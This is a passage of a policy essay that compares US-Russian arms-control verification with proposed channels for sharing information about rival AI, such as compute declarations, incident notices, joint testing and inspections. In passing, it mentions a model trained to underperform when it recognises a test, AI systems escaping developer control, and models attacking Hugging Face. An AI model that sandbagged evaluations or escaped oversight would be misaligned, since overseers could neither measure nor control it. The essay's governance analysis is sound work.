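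Real cases would be harder to interpret than the table suggests. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, with smaller releases in between, so it might take months to tell a stop from an ordinary delay. Even then, the company might have withheld the model because it was dangerous, the ministry objected, paying customers mattered more, or the model was disappointing. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max fits several of these explanations. A foreign government would also need to know which ability caused the concern and how far ahead the model is before deciding how to respond, and it couldn't learn either from a missing release.

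## Open Skies and New START: what agreed inspections added to satellites

Between 2020 and 2026 the United States and Russia lost two agreed sources of information about each other's armed forces. The Open Skies Treaty had let them photograph each other's territory from aircraft, and New START had let them inspect each other's nuclear missiles. Both countries also had their own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call "national technical means" when they are used to check a rival's compliance. Many people thought satellites had made the Open Skies flights pointless, and some now say open models do the same to AI declarations. After the two treaties ended, governments learned how much they could find out without them.

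### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed observation flights in 1955, before anyone had satellites, and the Soviet Union rejected them as espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, when both sides had satellites. According to *The Open Skies Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2021), 24 countries signed the treaty in 1992, it came into force in 2002, and it had 34 members by 2020.

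A country planning a flight had to give 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and then present a route. The host could ask for changes for weather or safety, but could not close any part of its territory. Officials from the host country flew on board. The treaty allowed four types of sensor and limited their resolution, so the pictures showed airports, factories and railway lines but not the fine detail of electronic equipment. Members had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, and the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

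Even in 1992, most analysts expected Open Skies flights to add little to what American satellites showed. By 2020 commercial satellites took sharper pictures than the cameras the treaty allowed, and the notice period gave the host country time to suspend any exercise it wanted to hide. Russia also restricted flights over Kaliningrad, Moscow and part of its border with Georgia. The United States restricted flights over Hawaii in 2017 in protest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and left the treaty in November 2020. The Trump administration gave Russia's restrictions as its main reason for leaving, though the overlap with satellites must have made the decision easier. President Biden declined to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

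Defenders of the treaty mostly accepted that the United States could do without the pictures, but they pointed out that most members had no observation satellites. Woolf (2019), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that the American negotiator John Hawes had expected the other members to gain most and the United States to be "a major indirect beneficiary" of their greater confidence. The Moscow Times (2020) quoted two Hamburg researchers who warned that European allies would lose important intelligence. They also valued having observers and observed together in one aircraft.

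The other main defence was that members shared the images. The observing and observed countries both received the data from each flight, and any other member could buy it. A government that uses its own satellite images to expose a rival reveals how good its satellites are, and the rival can call the images fakes. Open Skies photographs avoided both problems, because everyone knew what the cameras could do and the rival had the same images. In 2014 Ukraine invited flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia.

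Open Skies flights were close to redundant for the United States, but not for its allies. The allies' case for the flights has since weakened too, because governments without satellites can buy commercial satellite images.

### What satellites could not count

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, judged that each side could probably check the first two limits with its satellites. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to hide. The warhead limit was harder to check, because one missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone and looks the same from above however many it carries.

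Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, estimated that Russia could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from about 834 to 1,197, and on its submarines from about 640 to 832. Adding these 555 warheads, more than a third of the treaty limit, would require no new missiles that a satellite could photograph.

New START's own measures supplied much of what was missing.

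| Measure | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Data exchange, twice a year | Total warheads, and the number at each missile and submarine base |
| Notices | Each missile's change of location or status, new types of missile, coming test launches |
| Unique identifiers | Which individual missile or bomber was which |
| Telemetry exchange | Flight data from some missile tests |
| Inspections, up to 18 a year | A direct count of the warheads on a missile the inspectors chose |

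By February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notices, nearly six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The treaty also made satellites more useful. It prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, and analysts could use notices of missile movements to decide where to look.

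The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors counted warheads. When they arrived at a base, the host had to declare how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host had to show them how many it carried. Each side could carry out up to ten of these inspections a year.

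Ten missiles out of several hundred sounds like a small sample, but it made large-scale cheating risky. If a fraction *f* of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, and inspectors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With ten picks, a country that cheats on one missile in ten has a 65 percent chance of being exposed within a year. The chance rises to 97 percent if it cheats on three in ten, but falls to about 10 percent if it cheats on one in a hundred. These figures assume that the host cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors see them. Inspections were therefore good at deterring large violations but could easily miss tiny ones. The State Department acknowledged that even full inspections and data "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the number of Russian warheads.

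### From certification to doubt

The United States and Russia stopped sharing information in stages. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after making only two each that year, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They kept exchanging data, and Bugos (2022) noted in *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* that they did so even a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notices. The United States withheld its own in return, though in May 2023 it voluntarily published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads.

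The State Department told Congress every year whether Russia was complying. Its finding for 2019 appears in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. State Department, 2020). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* covers the finding for 2020, and Schneider's *Trust Without Verification* (2022) discusses the one for 2021. The findings for 2022 and 2023 appear in work by the Arms Control Association and in Flatoff and Kimball's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (2024).

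| Year | Treaty information from Russia | American verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Data, notices and inspections | "certifies the Russian Federation to be in compliance" |
| 2020 | Data, notices, two inspections | Certified, with some unspecified questions |
| 2021 | Data and notices | Certified |
| 2022 | Data and notices | "unable to make a determination" about warheads throughout the year; probably under the limit at its end |
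| 2023 | None after February | "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit, but unverified |
| 2024 | None | "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" |

The State Department, quoted by Korda, also reported "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations" for 2022. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a small uncertainty prevented a firm verdict on compliance.

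In its report on 2024, the State Department still had "high confidence", based on American intelligence, that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits. But it called the lost data and inspections "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads, and it listed information that satellites could not provide on their own.

Schneider, a critic of the Biden administration's approach, raises a good objection to reading these reports as a simple record of evidence. He found it incredible that the government certified compliance for 2021 without any inspections. The verdict changed only after Russia refused inspections outright, which was itself a violation, so politics and law may have affected the wording. However, the State Department treated the refusal and the warhead count as separate issues. Analysts also had years of past counts and a steady supply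 of notices, so they could probably manage without inspectors for a while. Their task became much harder after the notices stopped too.

How much the lost information mattered depends on the decision being made. The State Department did not think Russia's violations threatened American security, and Korda cites a 2012 government study that found even a large Russian increase would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to strike back after an attack. The exact count was therefore nearly redundant for deterrence, but it was essential for deciding whether Russia was keeping the treaty or whether to sign another. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee responded to the report on 2022 by saying that military planners needed to assume Russia was breaking the limits or would do so. The report had not found this, but could not rule it out without inspections.

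New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. President Trump wanted a new treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side could send inspectors to check.

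The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out that the State Department's duty to report to Congress on Russian compliance also expired. Some of what the public knew about Russian missiles had come from those reports, so the public record became poorer along with the official one. In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

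### Promises without inspectors

In speeches in 1991 and 1992, the presidents of the United States and Russia also pledged to withdraw and destroy many short-range nuclear weapons, but they agreed on no checks. They never defined the terms precisely, and the State Department's 2020 compliance report says that the United States has to rely mainly on its own intelligence to judge what Russia did. The report concluded that Russia had not kept all its promises, partly because Russian officers had spoken publicly about training with weapons that Russia had promised to eliminate.

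The public record did expose a broken promise in this case, but the statements came out over about ten years and did not reveal how many weapons Russia had kept. Russia says it has cut these weapons by 75 percent, but the State Department could say only that the reduction was likely.

Some channels have carried false information. Under the Vienna Document, European and other states agree to notify each other of large military activities. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) reports that Russia accepted a Latvian inspection near the Ukrainian border in January 2022, then cancelled it, citing COVID-19. In mid-February, ten days before it invaded, Russia told Ukraine that it was not conducting any significant military activity that it had to report. The State Department estimated that one of the Russian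 forces near Ukraine had about 16,500 troops, above the 9,000 threshold for giving notice.

Anyone who relied on that declaration would have been worse informed than someone who looked at satellite pictures. Under Fearon's theory, a rival should ignore this kind of announcement, because Russia gave up nothing by making it. The cancelled inspection was more informative, since a country with nothing to hide would have had less reason to keep the Latvians out.

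### Iran: outside information and inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Iran has had an inspection agreement with it since 1974. The IAEA has no spy satellites, so it buys commercial images and accepts information from governments, both of which it has badly needed in Iran.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz. American researchers published satellite images of it that December. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The images had shown large buildings under construction, but not what Iran was putting in them. But without help from outsiders, the IAEA might not have found Natanz for years.

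A later case depended on secret intelligence. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had kept nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Iran denied it, and other governments knew that Israel had a motive to accuse it. Inspectors took samples there in 2019. According to the State Department's 2023 report, the IAEA detected particles of chemically processed uranium at Turquzabad and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan.

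Inspectors used Israel's intelligence to decide where to go, and their samples gave other governments evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel. The outside information made the institution more useful and became more credible once inspectors had checked it. But inspectors could not force Iran to explain the uranium. At the end of 2022, Iran had not credibly accounted for it, and the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's declarations were complete.

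### When agreed transparency made a difference

Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* looks for a general pattern in such cases. Besides Cambodia and the Golan Heights, it examines UN missions in Cyprus and Namibia and the meetings of the great powers after Napoleon's defeat. UN missions that helped to run elections and rebuild governments added more than missions that monitored buffer zones, which fits Lindley's finding that agreed transparency helps most where other information is scarce.

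Monitors on the ground can contradict a false claim, as in Namibia in 1989. Days before the country's election that November, South Africa's foreign minister announced that guerrillas were massing on the border, citing intercepted UN radio messages. UN observers there could report that this was not happening. The messages turned out to be forgeries, and the minister withdrew the claim.

Lindley also warns that transparency does not always reassure. It can reveal that a rival really is hostile, or make a threat clearer. That may still prevent a war if the other side then backs down.

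The two treaties fit his pattern. Open Skies flights photographed things that American satellites could already photograph, so they added little to American knowledge. New START's inspectors looked inside missiles, where information was scarce, and added much more. The Vienna Document's failure in 2022 resembles the weak inspections on the Golan Heights because monitors in both cases lacked the means to check what they were told.

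### How far the comparison goes

AI is much more open than nuclear weapons. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and tested it, which no foreign government could do with a Russian missile. A formal declaration about a released Chinese model would be at least as redundant to Washington as Open Skies flights were. An unreleased model is more like the warheads under a nose cone, because outsiders may know it exists but cannot see what it can do.

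However, inspecting such a model would be harder than counting warheads. New START used simple units that both sides had agreed on, even artificial ones, such as counting a bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. States have no agreed unit of AI capability, and CAISI's and Epoch AI's assessments of the same country's models can differ by months. Testing also establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, while an inspector can count the warheads they see exactly.

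Counting warheads reveals little about their design, and New START let the host cover them during inspections to hide their exact shape. But an inspector who left with a copy of a model's weights would have the model itself. At one byte per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit on a single 1.6-terabyte hard drive. Destroying a model in front of inspectors would also prove very little, because its owner could have kept a copy. Chips are more like missiles, since inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, and outside estimates of China's chip stock are still very uncertain.

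Models also change faster than missiles. Korda expected that loading extra warheads onto American missiles would take months. A developer can retrain a model or remove its safeguards much faster, so the version that inspectors test may not be the one in use a week later. Declarations every six months, as under New START, would be too slow for some purposes. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would more than double in that time.

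Missiles need silos, submarines or launch vehicles, which satellites can monitor for years. A developer that wanted to break a limit on AI capability could keep training an existing model in a data centre it already used for permitted work. It might not need new buildings or extra chips, in which case satellite images would show no change.

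## Which institutional channels could add information about rival AI

States could agree to supply information about AI through at least five channels: advance notice of major releases, verifiable declarations of training compute, incident reports, joint testing, and inspections to confirm that something is absent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a state checking an agreement has to confirm both that its rival's declared AI work is what the rival claims and that the rival is not doing large-scale undeclared work. Public sources help a little with the first task and hardly at all with the second. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to six stronger methods, one of which is espionage.

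### Notice before a major release

Under a notice agreement, the two states would define a major release, perhaps by training compute or by rank on an agreed test. A developer would notify its own government a fixed time before such a release, say 30 days, and report the model's test scores, its known dangers and whether the weights will be public. The government would pass this on to a named office in the other country, which would confirm receipt and could ask questions. The developer would send a second notice if it postponed or cancelled the release.

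Advance notice of a release would mainly give the other state time. With 30 days' notice, people who expected a model like Kimi K3 in early 2027 would have learned in mid-June 2026 that it was coming in July, and officials could have asked for cyber tests before the launch.

Both the developer and its government would have to consent to sharing, and developers have good reasons to refuse because competitors would want to know their launch dates and scores. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information held by the British and American AI institutes by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help competitors or attackers. Thurnherr puts pre-release test results in the most sensitive category and would withhold them until the model's release even from an international network of fellow institutes, so a direct rival could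 hardly expect to get them.

A state could cheat by calling a major release a minor one, or by using a model without ever releasing it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that America's new approval windows for AI models are voluntary, and that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so in a private research environment, before any window for an audit. The states could require notice when a company's own staff start using a model, but then no public launch would expose a missing notice.

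### Declared and checked training compute

DeepSeek published the compute it used for V3, but outsiders could only check that the figures were consistent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could go further:

1. The host state declares where its AI chips are. Inspectors count them and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
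2. Each data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run.
3. Inspectors pick some of these jobs and run parts of them again, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match the register.
4. The data centre shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden training run.

The last step is simple arithmetic, but it demands a nearly complete register. Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips like the ones that trained V3. In 90 days it has

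10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for at least 87 percent of the site's total to rule out another run of that size. If ten such sites each left only 5 percent unexplained, the unexplained time would add up to 10.8 million chip-hours, nearly enough for four runs the size of V3. A developer could use that time through distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

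*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts a treaty with far lower limits than existing laws set. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out V3, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed V3's chips reached, 16 chips would need almost six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only three weeks for 10²². A small hidden cluster could therefore still do some of the work that the treaty would monitor.

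Verified declarations would cover unreleased models, about which little is public. If a state learned that its rival had begun a training run ten times larger than any before, it would have months to prepare. But it would not know how good the resulting model would be, since developers keep getting more out of the same compute.

Data centre owners, developers and the host government would all have to consent, and re-running a job means handing over some of the code and data that companies guard most closely. A cheat could use smuggled chips that appear in no register, or record a training run as ordinary service to customers. To counter false records, engineers could link chips closely in groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Such a group can send text to customers but cannot exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart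 think this would take only small changes to existing technology, but they say most of the methods they review need years of research. Baker and colleagues likewise expect cheats could get around the hardware methods until there is substantial progress.

### Incident notices

Incident notices would cover accidents and attacks. The states would agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers or escaping its developer's control. A developer that discovered such an incident would tell its own government within a set number of hours. If the incident could affect the other state, the government would send a short notice over a line staffed day and night, stating what had happened, whether it was continuing and whose system was responsible. A fuller report would follow when investigators knew the cause.

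The victim of an attack often cannot find out who was behind it, as Hugging Face could not. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Investigations were still under way. A developer in any country could have helped if it had found traces of the attack in its own records.

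Incident reporting needs less cooperation from companies than the other channels do, because governments can compel their own developers to report. Governments would still have to agree to tell a rival about the incidents. Thurnherr would share definitions of AI incidents freely but withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, because they could show thieves where a company is vulnerable. A first notice could leave out those details and still name the system responsible.

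A developer could easily cheat by not reporting an incident that had no outside victim. Protecting whistleblowers would help, though Baker and colleagues warn that its effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A government could also attack deliberately and then send a notice calling the attack an accident. The recipient would have more reason to believe the notice if the attack stopped as soon as the developer shut the system down, but the attack could still have been deliberate and have already achieved its purpose.

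### Joint and mirrored testing

In a joint test, officials from two states test the same model. In a mirrored test, each state runs an agreed test on its own developers' models and shares the results with the other. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly, but their countries are allies and the model came from a third country. Two rivals would want to test each other's closed and unreleased models without either side giving away secrets.

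Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that protects whatever runs inside it. Both sides would first inspect and approve the test software. The developer would load the model, and the chip would check that the model's code and weights matched those the developer uses in training or offers to customers. The chip would then run the test and release only the scores, keeping the weights hidden from the testers and the questions hidden from the developer. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this technology, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

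Joint tests could provide evidence about models that outsiders can't download or buy access to. They would give the two states an agreed measure of capability, so they wouldn't have to argue over whether a gap was three months or eight. The developer, its government and the testing institute would all need to consent. Thurnherr favours freely sharing testing standards and software, such as the British institute's Inspect platform, but deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, because attackers could use those methods too.

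A cheat could submit a weaker model and hide its best one. Checking the weights only proves that the submitted model is one the developer uses, not that it is the strongest. The developer could also train the model to do badly when it recognises a test. Mirrored testing requires the least access but provides the least assurance, because each state evaluates its own models. Even an honest joint test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

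### Inspection to confirm absence

None of these channels can show that a rival has no secret project. To look for one, inspectors would search mainly for chips, because a model that nobody is running can be hidden on a hard drive. The host state would declare its chips and large data centres. Inspectors would compare the declared total with chipmakers' production and sales records, and a total lower than the records imply would suggest hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a hidden data centre may look like any other building. If intelligence or a whistleblower pointed to a suspicious site, inspectors could demand to visit it at short notice, which arms control treaties call a challenge inspection. They would count its chips, examine its power supply and interview its staff.

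No single method would be reliable, so Baker and colleagues propose six that could each provide evidence of a violation largely independently of the others:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
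- national intelligence.

If three of these methods each had a one-in-three chance of catching a violation, and each worked independently, together they would catch it with a probability of

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70 percent

In practice these channels would probably do worse, because a state that hid a site from its own staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Inspections would require the host government to admit foreigners to sites it had not chosen, possibly including military ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". They argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could check compliance only by seeing both military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies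 form a cartel and enforce standards that make military AI easier to recognise, such as separate hardware. That would avoid some intrusive inspections, but it would not show whether a company had a hidden general-purpose model.

A state could cheat by delaying inspectors while staff moved equipment, or by spreading its chips among many small sites. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller secret project could go undetected even under a well-run system.

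### How far an inspection should change a belief

In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said of Chinese developers that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". An example with invented numbers shows how much an inspection could do to settle such a suspicion.

Suppose a state gives 40 percent odds that a rival is hiding a model much stronger than its public ones. It then finds nothing in the public record. If the hidden model exists, there is a 90 percent chance of public silence, since leaks are rare. If it doesn't exist, silence is certain. The state should now believe in the hidden model with a probability of

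(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1) = 37.5 percent

Silence has hardly reassured it. Now suppose inspectors visit and find nothing. If they had a 70 percent chance of catching a hidden model, they would miss one 30 percent of the time, and the new estimate is

(0.375 × 0.3) / (0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 1) ≈ 15 percent

If the rival chose which sites they could visit, the chance of detecting the model might be only 20 percent. A clean result would then leave the estimate at about 32 percent.

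| Evidence | Chance that the rival is hiding a stronger model |
|---|---|
| Before looking | 40% |
| Public silence | 37.5% |
| Silence and a clean inspection of sites the rival chose | 32% |
| Silence and a clean inspection with a 70% chance of detection | 15% |
| Silence and two independent inspections of that quality, both clean | 5% |

If the state would start a crash programme at any probability above 25 percent, the restricted inspection would slightly change its belief but not its decision, while the better inspection would change both. Repeated visits are useful only if each has a fresh chance of finding something. If the rival never keeps the model at the sites it opens, further visits to those sites will reveal nothing more.

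A state would also have to guess how good its inspectors are. A rival that allowed only a weak inspection could still advertise the clean result, and a government that took it at face value would be too confident.

### Statements on the record and common knowledge

A channel can add something even when both governments already know the facts, because an official declaration commits a named government to a definite claim that others can hold it to. DeepSeek never publicly confirmed the leaked figure of 20,000 chips, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its word if the true number turned out to be 40,000. Refusing an inspection is also attributable to a named government. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, so the inspecting state would not need to prove what the rival was hiding.

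Joint statements can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose the American and Chinese governments have each tested a downloadable model and found that it can shut down hospital networks. Each would restrict similar models if it expected the other to do the same, but neither can tell whether the other's testers found the danger, so both wait. A test report signed by both would not be redundant. Neither government would learn anything new about the model, but each would learn that the other had also found the danger.

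In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government might attack because it feared that a rival's AI was about to make a disarming first strike possible, even if no such strike were technically feasible. Sarah Kreps similarly sees the greatest danger in the long period of uncertainty before AI matches people across most kinds of work, when states may misjudge each other. Shared facts would help with both problems, provided leaders believed them.

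### What existed in December 2026

Existing rules on reporting AI incidents stop at national borders. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under both laws, developers report to American authorities. Federal officials could in principle pass a warning to Beijing, but neither law creates a channel for doing so.

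The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is international but does not include the main rivals. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign, so the declaration covers some of the most important American developers but not their government.

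The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to build a public repository. Chinese officials could read the published results, though the sensitive ones are probably more useful to a rival. The signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration therefore raises the idea of an incident channel but sets no procedure or deadline. Its published versions also differ, as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not.

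Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has a better chance of reaching both rivals, because the United States and China belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. As of early December, the compact was only an aim, with no agreed text.

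The official US-China talks on AI in 2024 did not require anyone to supply data on a schedule. Neither did the terms for new talks that a Chinese state-linked account set out in August 2026. Either side can use a meeting to give a warning, but only if both agree to meet, which they are least likely to do in a crisis.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a faster unilateral alternative in which the US Commerce Department would publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. In June, CNAS counted only three published assessments and complained that all had appeared weeks or months late. That criticism is a little harsh on CAISI, which published its results on DeepSeek V4 a week after the model's release. A 72-hour deadline would still clearly help defenders, though rushed testers would probably miss some of a model's abilities.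 CNAS also wants American officials to meet allies every month to share what they know about Chinese AI.

The 72-hour proposal requires no Chinese consent as long as the models are public, but it provides no information about non-public models. It also does little to build trust. The Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of the CNAS report in September, with an introduction that called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking.

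| Arrangement | Status | Would information pass between the US and China? |
|---|---|---|
| California incident law | in force | no |
| New York incident law | from January 2027 | no |
| Paris Call | signed, with no deadlines | only what signatories publish |
| Manchester Compact | proposed for 2027 | yes, if both countries join and carry it out |
| US-China talks | occasional | only what officials choose to tell each other |
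| 72-hour assessments | proposed | no, though Chinese officials could read the published results |

### Could more information make the race worse?

More information can make a race more dangerous if it shows two rivals that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues work out when this outweighs the benefits. Each of the two states in their model of a technology race has a research capability *x*, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is

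*k* = *x* − *s*

State 1 beats state 2 with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead in performance is. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number η represents enmity, and when it is near 1, losing the race is almost as bad as a disaster.

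The danger of a close race is clearest when the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public. A leader ahead by Δ then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 or more allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 reduces the leader's safety level to 0.11, which means an 89 percent chance of disaster. The weaker state is even less careful, and the leader cannot slow down without risking its lead.

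But secrecy has dangers too. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak one takes large risks because it fears that it is behind. With η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The range of capabilities also matters. If the better performer always wins, the risk of disaster under the model's formulas is about 49 percent with either public or private information when μ is 1.44. When μ is 3, the risk is 27 percent with public information and 13 percent with private information.

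Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information would have removed one reason to hurry. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Americans learned that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme that had been delayed. These cases illustrate the model but don't prove it, since both governments had many other reasons to act as they did.

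AI in 2026 has some features of the dangerous case. The best American and Chinese public models are only months apart, and Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that states will see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making AI companies cut corners on safety. Companies could cut more if they learned that a rival's unreleased model was almost as good as their own.

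This objection is strongest against joint tests and notices of new models, which reveal capability. Even there, it applies only to information that isn't already public, so it is no reason to keep quiet about released models. It is much weaker against incident notices, which reveal accidents, and against inspections that find nothing, which would make a state less afraid of a hidden rival. In the model, states also cannot make or check promises about the safety levels they choose. Verified limits on training would change that, because each state could slow down with some assurance that the other was doing the same.
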